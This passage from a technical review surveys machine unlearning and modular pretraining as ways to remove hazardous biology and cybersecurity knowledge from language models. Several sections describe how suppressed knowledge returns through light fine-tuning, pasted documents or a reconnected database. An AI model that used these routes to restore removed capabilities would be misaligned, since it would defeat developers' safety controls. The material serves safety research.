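Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, built an image classifier with one memory entry per training image. A frozen network computes a fixed key for each image, and training fills that image's entry with details that help classify it. The classifier learns from the image and its entry together. Training randomly hides one or the other so that the classifier doesn't depend entirely on either. To classify a new image, the system finds the entries with the most similar keys and combines the resulting predictions.

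Deleting an image means deleting its key and entry, which takes almost no time. On CIFAR-10, the approximate unlearning methods in the comparison took between 106 and 1,941 seconds. After a random 10% of the training images were deleted, the model's scores differed by an average of 0.56 percentage points from those of a model of the same design retrained without those images. The scores covered accuracy and membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training data.

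Deletion is certain to remove the images only from the memory. The classifier's weights also learned from those images, and deletion leaves the weights unchanged. Laguna and colleagues say their design encourages separation between the memory and the weights but does not formally guarantee it. When they tested the classifier without its memory, membership inference did little better than chance. This is useful evidence, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

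*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) couples a memory to models that predict a person's age group or facial attributes. The memory is a modern Hopfield network, which stores patterns and answers a query with a weighted mixture of those most similar to it. Each pattern is the average of the features that the main network extracts from one person's photographs. Removing a person's pattern guarantees that the memory can no longer return it. But the main network has already been trained on the photographs, so Fan and colleagues also fine-tune the whole model, using the retained data and one photograph of the person.

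The method was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining. The paper offers no proof that the weights have forgotten the person, and tests this only with membership inference by an attacker who can query the model. An attacker who could read the model's weights or stored patterns might learn more.

### Which part of a hazardous capability is a list of facts

An LMLM moves facts into a database and leaves language skills in the weights. Zhao and colleagues found that this did not harm general language understanding. Their 382M model averaged 37.8% on five tests, against 37.7% for the ordinary model. Both scores are close to the 30.7% expected from random guessing, so tests of models this small provide little evidence about demanding reasoning.

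*Co-LMLM* and the original LMLM study did not test hazardous knowledge. The closest evidence on how facts and skills separate comes from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which added a lookup table called Engram to a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters. The table stores learned numbers for short sequences of tokens, such as "Alexander the Great". When the researchers switched the table off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the table, so some of these losses may come from its sudden removal.

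Engram did not cleanly separate factual recall from other skills. Adding it improved reasoning, programming and mathematics even more than recall, apparently because the lookups left more of the network free for other work. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) found that on scientific problems, this kind of memory can supply a missing association but can also disrupt reasoning that the model already does correctly. Removing a memory could therefore weaken some skills, leave others unchanged and improve a few.

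How much a fact database could limit a hazardous capability is so far a matter of argument. In cybersecurity, a database could easily hold a list of software versions with a known flaw, but finding a new flaw in unfamiliar code is a skill, with no single entry to delete. In biology, the properties of an organism are facts, but working out why an experiment failed takes judgement that a model could learn from thousands of ordinary papers. LMLM pretraining masks the marked facts in those papers but still trains the weights on the rest. Deleting the facts would therefore probably lower a model's WMDP score more than its practical ability, since many WMDP questions test isolated facts.

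The missing facts are also easy to put back. Engram's results suggest that a model without its factual memory can still read and use a document in the prompt, so a user could paste in a relevant paper. Someone with a copy of an LMLM could connect a new database. Feldman and colleagues' method can add facts by marking them in new text and running the text through the model once, with no further training. *Search From the Start* (2026) trains models to search for outside information from the beginning of pretraining, and a model that does this well could use a hazardous source as easily as a harmless one. An elicitation test for such models should therefore state which documents and databases the tester may supply and how much fine-tuning is allowed.

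Deletion seems most useful for facts that are rare and hard for users to find. LMLMs already rely heavily on their databases for such facts, because small models memorise them poorly. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could keep hazardous entries in a separate database and connect it only for vetted laboratories. Other users would still have the model's general skills but would have to find the missing facts themselves.

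## Approximate unlearning in ordinary neural networks

A developer who wants an ordinary network to forget something can only change its existing weights, because the network has no shard to retrain, no stored sum to subtract from and no database entry to delete. Most methods train the finished model a little longer on samples of what it should forget and samples of what it should keep. They differ mainly in the loss they use for the samples to be forgotten.

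### Gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set $F$:

$$w' = w + \eta\,\nabla \ell(w; F)$$

In simple enough networks, one such step comes close to retraining. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer. Long training drives a linear classifier towards weights that are a sum over the training examples, up to an overall scale:

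$$w \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

Each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight that training gives to example $i$. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of $y_i x_i$, so a step of the right size cancels that example's term, much like subtraction from a vector-symbolic memory. Retraining would also readjust the other $\lambda_i$, but only slightly if the examples are nearly perpendicular, as the proof assumes. Long random vectors meet that condition, but documents about virology probably don't, because they overlap so much with each other and with the rest of biology.

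In practice, gradient ascent takes many steps and has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a text keeps rising as its probability falls towards zero. The method therefore continues to change weights that other abilities depend on. Gradient difference, a common variant, adds ordinary training on retained data to limit the damage.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the loss itself. Let $r$ be the probability the model gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability the original model gave it. Gradient ascent lowers $\log r$, which has no minimum. NPO lowers this instead:

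$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start, when $r = 1$, NPO's update is the same size as gradient ascent's. It shrinks as the text becomes much less likely than it was under the original model. The name comes from preference training, in which a model learns from both preferred and rejected answers, though NPO uses only the rejected ones.

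### How RMU misdirects a model

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues adopted in place of CUT, does not train on the model's answers at all. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a list of numbers called a hidden state. RMU picks one layer and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim F}\,\lVert h_w(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim R}\,\lVert h_w(t) - h_{w_0}(t) \rVert^2$$

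where $h_w(t)$ is the hidden state for token $t$ at that layer, and $w_0$ stands for the original weights.

The first term pulls the hidden state of every token of hazardous text towards the same point, $c\,u$, where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far along it the point lies. If every hidden state reached that point, the later layers would receive the same numbers whatever the hazardous text was about, so their output could not depend on which question was asked.

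The second term keeps the hidden states of retained text close to their values in the original model, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Without this term, training could minimize the first term by mapping every input to $c\,u$, which would make the model useless.

RMU usually changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers keep their original weights, including any that encode knowledge of virology, but no longer receive usable input. Further training that restores this input could recover the knowledge without teaching it again.

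### Nine methods on three open models

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) is the strongest current test of these methods. Jin and colleagues applied nine of them to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, but the nine methods only adjust weights and remove no part of the model. The researchers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing the methods with REX, their own design for moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts, but they tuned each method with a search based on its original paper.

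Each method had to remove biology and, separately, cybersecurity from all three models, which makes 54 attempts. Jin and colleagues count a model as collapsed if its score on any of four general tests falls below half the original. By that standard 25 of the 54 attempts destroyed the model:

| Method | Collapsed, out of 6 attempts |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6 |
| CEU, which uses a different cross-entropy loss | 6 |
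| WGA and SatImp, which reweight the loss on each token | 5 each |
| Gradient difference | 3, all in cybersecurity |
| NPO, its simplified form SimNPO, PDU (which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem) and RMU | 0 |

Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's biology questions to 25.0%, the level of guessing. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 28.1% and its score on school mathematics problems to zero. Gradient difference did damage that a developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have missed. After it removed cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, the model still scored 78.6% on MMLU, but its mathematics score had fallen from 85.8% to zero.

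RMU looked much better. It cut Qwen3.5's biology score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left MMLU at 82.4%. Jin and colleagues then gave every surviving model the same ordinary fine-tuning, on 250 million tokens of general instructions from which they had removed the life-science material. This table gives the WMDP biology scores before and after that fine-tuning:

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
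|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| PDU | 47.8% → 81.8% | 54.8% → 82.7% | 69.4% → 78.5% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 77.4% |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% | 76.9% → 77.6% | 65.0% → 67.8% |
| SimNPO | 76.4% → 77.5% | 74.6% → 75.6% | 64.3% → 66.9% |

On Qwen3.5, RMU lost seven-eighths of its effect after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning is very unlikely to have taught the models enough biology to explain this, since it raised the scores of models that had not undergone unlearning by at most 1.1 points. Most of the recovered knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights, though a model that had never learned the biology would have been a better comparison.

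NPO's scores barely rebounded, but NPO had removed little. On Qwen3.5, it lowered the biology score by 6.8 points and the MMLU score by 5, which looks more like mild general damage than targeted forgetting.

Cybersecurity scores rebounded less. With RMU, Gemma 4's score rose from 26.8% to 35.7%, compared with 50.8% originally, so nearly two-thirds of the reduction remained. The reason is unclear, but the fine-tuning data may have been less relevant to the skills those questions need.

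Jin and colleagues also ran RMU on its own with the settings they use inside REX. Intern-S2 then scored 33.3% on WMDP biology and 85.8% on the ten most closely related MMLU subjects, which are in biology and health. The same fine-tuning brought the WMDP score back to 81.0%, so the low score did not show that the knowledge had been removed. Doshi and Stickland saw the same kind of recovery in 2024, and the newer methods in this comparison did not prevent it.

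### Facts that outlast the answers

A model can also keep traces of a fact even when it fails every question about that fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 20 invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts when it gets cold. When the training simply repeated each fact, the model finished by answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly.

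O'Neill and colleagues then looked at the log-probability of each fact, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a sentence stating it. Over three runs, they found 54 cases in which the model got every question about a fact wrong. In the median case, 69% of the log-probability gained in training remained. If training had made a sentence a million times more likely, keeping 69% of the log-probability gain would leave it about 14,000 times more likely than before training.

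About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, so newer facts seem to have crowded out the older ones without erasing them.

The forgetting in this experiment came from later training, not from an unlearning method. O'Neill and colleagues also did not show that anyone could recover the facts, and a high probability for one sentence is only indirect evidence. But the experiment does show how a model can score zero on a test that counts correct answers while its weights still carry a strong trace of the facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports a similar gap for actual unlearning methods on a benchmark of news articles, where a little fine-tuning on part of the forget set brought back the rest. It recommends examining hidden states as well as answers.

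### Why forgetting damages other knowledge

Unlearning methods damage other abilities partly because the same weights serve many subjects. A method from Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, makes this easy to see, because it removes a concept with a single formula. For each layer with weights $W$, it computes

$$W^{+} = W\,\Sigma^{+}\left(\Sigma^{+} + \Sigma^{-}\right)^{\dagger}$$

and subtracts $W^{+}$ from $W$. Here $\Sigma^{+}$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the layer's inputs for the concept to be forgotten, $\Sigma^{-}$ is the same sum for everything else, and $\dagger$ marks a kind of matrix inverse. These are the same kind of sums that ridge regression uses.

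Suppose cat pictures contribute 9 units to some direction in a layer's input. If all other pictures contribute nothing, the formula removes the layer's whole response in that direction without affecting the other pictures. If they contribute 1 unit, it removes 9/10 of the response to both cat pictures and other pictures. If they contribute 9 units, it removes half, which damages the layer's response to the other pictures and still leaves half of its response to cats.

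Researchers call this overlap entanglement. They had long suspected that it increases the collateral damage from unlearning, but had mostly tested the idea by changing the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the model instead. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia with a form of gradient routing, in which each article's label determines which weights it may update. Biology articles could update only a small group of weights. This rule applied for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

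Three measures of the hidden states confirmed that biology moved further from other subjects as routing increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Wybitul and colleagues left the biology weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4:

- With RMU and with WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on unrelated text as the model without routing.
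- With a method that trains on retained data while pushing the weights away from their original values, the model without routing lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models. Gradient routing may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, and models this small may not behave like large ones. Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in unrelated subjects. These three fields are closer to biology, and the unlearning methods were given no examples from them to preserve.

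Two other papers support this. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to NPO that pushes the hidden states of forgotten and retained text apart, and reports that this makes unlearning easier and more stable. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) derives a trade-off between removing a concept robustly and preserving related concepts, and shows that the trade-off worsens as the concepts become more entangled. If this also holds for language models, hazardous biology would be hard to remove robustly without damaging knowledge of ordinary biology, because the two overlap so much.

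### Certificates from clipping and noise

None of the methods so far comes with a proof for large networks, but adding enough noise can hide what a network learned from the forget set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do this in three stages:

1. Treat all the weights as one long vector, and shrink it to length $C_0$ if it is longer.
2. Train on the retain set for $T$ steps. At each step, clip the slope to length $C_1$ and add random noise to every weight.
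3. Once the certificate holds, continue with normal training on the retain set.

Each step in the second stage is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda w_t\right) + \xi_t$$

where $g_t$ is the slope on retained data, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the step shrinks the weights, and $\xi_t$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

The proof follows two models through these steps, one that learned from the forget set and one that did not. After the first stage they are at most $2C_0$ apart. Clipping limits how much further apart each step can push them, and the noise gradually makes them indistinguishable. With $\lambda = 0$, the noise needed is

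$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\left(C_0 + C_1\,\eta\,T\right)^2$$

The third stage cannot weaken the certificate, because it uses only retained data.

The proof works for a loss of any shape and for any method of training the original model. The amount of noise also doesn't depend on how many documents are in the forget set, which is a big advantage over differential privacy for deleting a whole domain. However, Koloskova and colleagues use a less demanding reference than usual, a retrained model that has gone through the same clipping and noise. The certificate would therefore still hold if both models were useless.

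In one of their runs, on a network with 20,000 weights, the first stage limited the weight vector to a length of 20, and each step then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each weight. The noise vector added at each step had a length of about 35, more than the weight vector itself. Accuracy fell almost to zero within 30 steps, but normal training then recovered it faster than training from scratch. The method needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 for retraining. It needed 23 or 24 to reach 50%, compared with 30, so the saving shrinks as the target accuracy rises.

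The total length of the noise also grows with the number of weights, which makes the method harder to use on large networks. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to a small vision transformer with millions of weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of normal training.

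They also give a reason why unlearning with this kind of certificate can hardly be faster than retraining. The certificate applies to any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose that 1,000 steps reliably turn the trained model into a good, certified one. The certificate then implies that 1,000 steps from random weights, which is training from scratch on the retain set, would give almost the same result. Retraining would therefore take only 1,000 steps too.

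Dolgova and Stich avoid this by measuring how far apart models trained with and without the deleted data end up, and adding only enough noise to cover that distance rather than the worst case. They also split the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. When they deleted one class from CIFAR-10, their model had a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for a retrained model. The deletion took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

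The certificate now depends on an accurate measurement of the distance. Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs, where one run in each pair left out the kind of data to be deleted. This makes sense for a developer who expects many similar deletion requests. But if the developer only wants to remove virology once, they could release the model trained without it in the first pair.

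Zhang and colleagues proved that a certificate limits how much of the deleted knowledge can return when someone changes the weights by a small amount, but fine-tuning can make larger changes.

### An audit of certified and uncertified methods

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, July 2026) tested whether such guarantees hold in practice. The auditor trains a model on the retain set and a random half of some candidate data, then unlearns that half. The auditor then guesses, from the unlearned model alone, which candidates had been in the training data. Frequent correct guesses give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

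On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, plain fine-tuning on the retain set had an $\varepsilon$ of at least 81.5 and gradient ascent at least 79.5. These figures cover thousands of images together, so they don't mean the auditor was certain about each one. The highest value, 142.5, came from a Newton-style method that has a certificate for convex losses, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues had used it on a deep network, where the proof does not apply. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning scored only 0.17, so the same method can leave obvious traces in one model and almost none in another.

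The audit estimated an $\varepsilon$ near zero for the certified methods, which is consistent with their proofs but is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate stayed near zero even when the noise was so low that the certified $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, a value that guarantees nothing. The audit also used a different test for these methods, with six large batches of images instead of 4,500 single images. With only six batches, even perfect guessing would have given a single-digit $\varepsilon$. One of the certified methods, which rewinds to an earlier checkpoint and adds noise at the end, started from a model with about 4% accuracy, so there was little to remove.

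The largest audited network with a reported size had 825,220 parameters. Nobody seems to have produced a useful certificate of this kind for a language model with billions of parameters.

### What approximate methods are good for

Approximate methods take much less computation than retraining. In Dolgova and Stich's comparison, gradient ascent removed an image class in 0.15 minutes, about 300 times faster than retraining. Kwon and colleagues' formula needs only one pass of the data through the network, and the developer can reuse the resulting sums to remove any combination of concepts.

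Approximate methods also work on models that already exist. Developers can't shard a finished model or replay a training run they didn't log, but many have old checkpoints. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* describes a method called Model State Arithmetic, which takes a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data and trains it briefly on that data. The method then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the final model. This change only estimates the data's effect during the original training, because it leaves out the effects on later steps. But the method doesn't require rerunning those steps, and the researchers found that even very early checkpoints worked.

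The protection that suppression gives depends on who can change the weights. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it, customers cannot undo RMU by further training. They would have to find prompts that bypass it, and the developer can add refusals and filters. The developer can also apply RMU last, so that its own training does not reverse the effect. Once the weights are public, fine-tuning by a user with no interest in biology may accidentally restore most of the knowledge, as the fine-tuning of Qwen3.5 did.

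RMU can also supplement a stronger method. Jin and colleagues apply a light version of it after cutting out REX's removable experts, because some hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the network.

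## Language models pretrained with removable modules

Hazardous knowledge is difficult to remove with approximate methods because an ordinary network stores it in the same weights as harmless knowledge. A developer who controls pretraining can instead choose which weights will learn the hazardous material and delete those weights later. How well this works depends on how much the remaining weights also learned from that material.

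### One expert for each domain

The two main parts of each layer in a language model are attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which then processes each position separately. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight kinds of text, including medical papers, court opinions and product reviews, and gave each kind its own feedforward networks, called experts. All eight kinds shared the attention weights and the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token.

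To remove a domain, the developer switches off its experts. Gururangan and colleagues compared the result with a model retrained without that domain, with out-of-copyright books in its place. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On medical papers, perplexity was 12.4 with the medical experts, 18.6 without them and 21.9 for the retrained model. The gap between the last two figures suggests that the shared weights retained some information from the medical papers. Across all eight domains, perplexity averaged 28.5 after switching off the experts and 30.6 after retraining without the domain. They state that removing an expert does not guarantee forgetting, because every domain trains the shared weights.

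### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique that Wybitul and colleagues later used to separate biology from other subjects. In its simplest form, the update for a group of weights $w_g$ is

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g - \eta\, m_g(c)\,\nabla_{w_g}\, \ell(w; B)$$

where $c$ is the label of batch $B$, and the mask $m_g(c)$ is 1 if text with that label may update the group and 0 if it may not. The mask changes only the update. The whole network still takes part in predicting the text, so the weights that learn virology can rely on grammar and general biology stored elsewhere.

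Cloud and colleagues make a language model with a removable part by adding extra neurons to some layers and training the model from scratch. When training on text to be forgotten, they reduce or reverse the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that most of the learning happens in the extra neurons. They then delete the extra neurons and fine-tune the model briefly on retained text to repair the damage from the deletion.

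Routing a small amount of data can also affect how a model learns related data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues sent the updates for a single token, "California", to one component of a model's hidden state. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that component included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates had not been routed. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that labelled text first creates useful features in the removable part of the network, and that these features then help predict related unlabelled text. This would lower the error on that text and so weaken the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

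They tested absorption on a small model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, deleting the extra neurons removed more than filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. The advantage remained after further training on 64 stories from the forget set. However, the model also became worse at other stories, and more so when routing applied to more data. When every story had the right label, filtering was the most robust method.

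A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons at first hurt performance on general web text even more than on biology papers. After a brief repair and then retraining on two biology papers, the loss on other biology papers was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. But two papers are very little data for trying to recover the lost capability.

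### How SGTM divides the weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads (parallel units within the attention part) and feedforward neurons in every layer for the material to be removed. Three rules govern training, shown here for biology:

| Training text | Weights active | Weights updated |
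|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as another subject | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule prepares the general weights to work alone, which they must do after the developer sets the removable weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues' method blocks the error signal partway through the network, which distorts the updates to the weights behind the block. SGTM lets the signal pass through the whole network and discards the updates to the general weights only at the end. When Shilov and colleagues used both methods to remove biology knowledge, the model trained with the earlier method ended at about the level a filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

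### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's automatic classifier labelled the articles. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Of the other articles, a random 10% kept their labels and the rest counted as unlabelled. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer.

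They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter left out only the biology articles, while the strict one also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science, where a lot of biology appears. Losses are hard to interpret directly, so Shilov and colleagues worked out how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could have done as well with 38% less compute:

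| Compute penalty | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

On general subjects, the filtered models did better than an ordinary model because they trained on more general text with the compute that filtering freed. SGTM did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

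The final losses alone are not a fair comparison, because a model that is bad at everything would also score badly on biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted biology loss against general loss throughout training. At any given level of general ability, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. SGTM can do better than filtering because both filters leave in the training data articles that contain biology but aren't labeled as biology. It also kept much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter.

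Next they fine-tuned every model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The whole training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so this was a demanding test. SGTM relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never trained on the labelled articles, which is the most important comparison. Its slightly lower general ability could explain part of this resistance, but when Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, it still took about as long to relearn biology as the weak-filter model. Its biology loss fell faster than that model's at first, though,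 so some of the knowledge was probably still easy to recover.

### What happens to unlabelled data

Wikipedia's labels contain an unknown number of mistakes. To control this number, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish among the unlabelled text and tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish.

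In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000 out of 144 million, or 0.7%. A filtered model has a leakage of 100% on this measure, because it learns from unlabeled Spanish as it does from any other text. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it was lower in larger models, though even the largest model was tiny.

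The weight updates give some support to absorption. Without masking, Spanish text changed the removable weights much more, relative to their size, than it did the general weights. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage.

Spanish is also an unusually easy target because its words differ from English words in almost every sentence. Virology shares most of its vocabulary with the rest of biology, so a hidden virology paper may leak more than a hidden Spanish story.

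### GRAM's core and modules

A removable part could also let a developer offer two versions of a model from one training run, a full one for vetted laboratories and a reduced one for everyone else. SGTM's main configuration does not do this well. Its biology penalty was already 85% before removal because so few weights were allowed to learn the subject. With a larger removable part and looser masking, the penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after.

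Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. The feedforward part of each layer consists of a large core network and a small module for each restricted domain. Its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to that part of the layer, $E_i$ is the module for domain $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. No component has to learn where to send each token, because the developer sets the switches. The attention weights and embeddings belong to the core.

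Two settings control training. The first, $p_{as}$, is the probability that a batch from a restricted domain also updates the core. The second, $p_{cr}$, is the probability that a core batch also switches on a module, chosen at random. The main experiments used $p_{as} = 0.5$ and $p_{cr} = 0.2$, which gives these rules:

| Training text | Active besides the core | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Nothing in 80% of batches, one random module in 20% | Everything active |
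| Virology | The virology module | The module always, the core in half of batches |
| Unlabelled | All modules | All |

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, which is similar to SGTM's penalty. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on domain $i$ as training goes on. They then fit a curve to these losses,

$$L_i(s) = A_i\,(s + s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

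where $s$ is the number of training steps and the other symbols are constants chosen to fit. Inverting the curve turns any loss into a number of steps. For a model with loss $\ell$ on the domain, and an ordinary model that finishes with loss $\ell_{\text{base}}$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell)}{L_i^{-1}(\ell_{\text{base}})}$$

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If the model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its virology ratio is 0.6. A good design has ratios near 1 on all the subjects kept and low ratios on the subjects removed.

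Even perfect removal would not bring the ratio to zero, because much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which the model could still predict. Filtering is therefore a more useful baseline than zero. The ratios also can't be compared with SGTM's penalties, which came from a series of fully trained models of different sizes.

The fullest set of figures comes from a model with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, with four restricted topics such as alien encounters:

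| Compute ratio | Core | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

MaxEnt, an approximate method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it is meant to forget. Fine-tuning undid nearly all of its effect. DEMix's low scores on removed topics are little evidence that removal worked, because it did badly on everything. Its domains share no feedforward network, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small portion of the stories.

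### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. The four restricted domains were papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain added about 40 million tokens. The general papers were included to teach the core how papers are formatted, so that a module would be left to learn the subject matter.

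GRAM and filtering scored about the same on core text, kept domains and removed domains, and resisted fine-tuning about equally well. Switching on the virology module raised the virology ratio to about 0.98. Several modules could also work at once without lowering one another's scores, although they were never all switched on together for labelled text during training. Four modules therefore give 16 possible combinations.

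Filtering needs a separate training run for each version of the model. Roland and colleagues counted five versions, one with the core alone and four with one domain added, so GRAM used a fifth of the compute. The four modules have 49.2 million parameters each, so the developer must store about 197 million more, roughly a quarter of the model's size, but a model serving one domain runs only one module. GRAM saves compute only when a developer wants several versions, since one who wants a single model without virology can filter the data and train once.

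Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training data for larger models. As size increased, filtered models fell further behind on the removed domains, while their core scores stayed level. This is probably because small models spend most of their training learning general language, while large ones learn more that is specific to each domain. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, but the two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with the module on was unexpectedly high, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they trained that model.

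Roland and colleagues tested elicitation by fine-tuning each model on only 512 sequences from a removed domain, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. This was 1.3% of the domain's training text for models with 800 million parameters but about 0.2% for those with 5 billion, so larger models resisted elicitation more partly because the test was weaker relative to their training. SGTM's fine-tuning test used up to 175 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the capability, even from a filtered model.

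Both teams measured only how well their models predict text. Shilov and colleagues thought their models were too small for a test like WMDP to be meaningful. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as training a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Some Anthropic researchers worked on GRAM, and the company calls the results preliminary. It has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

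### Training with half the labels

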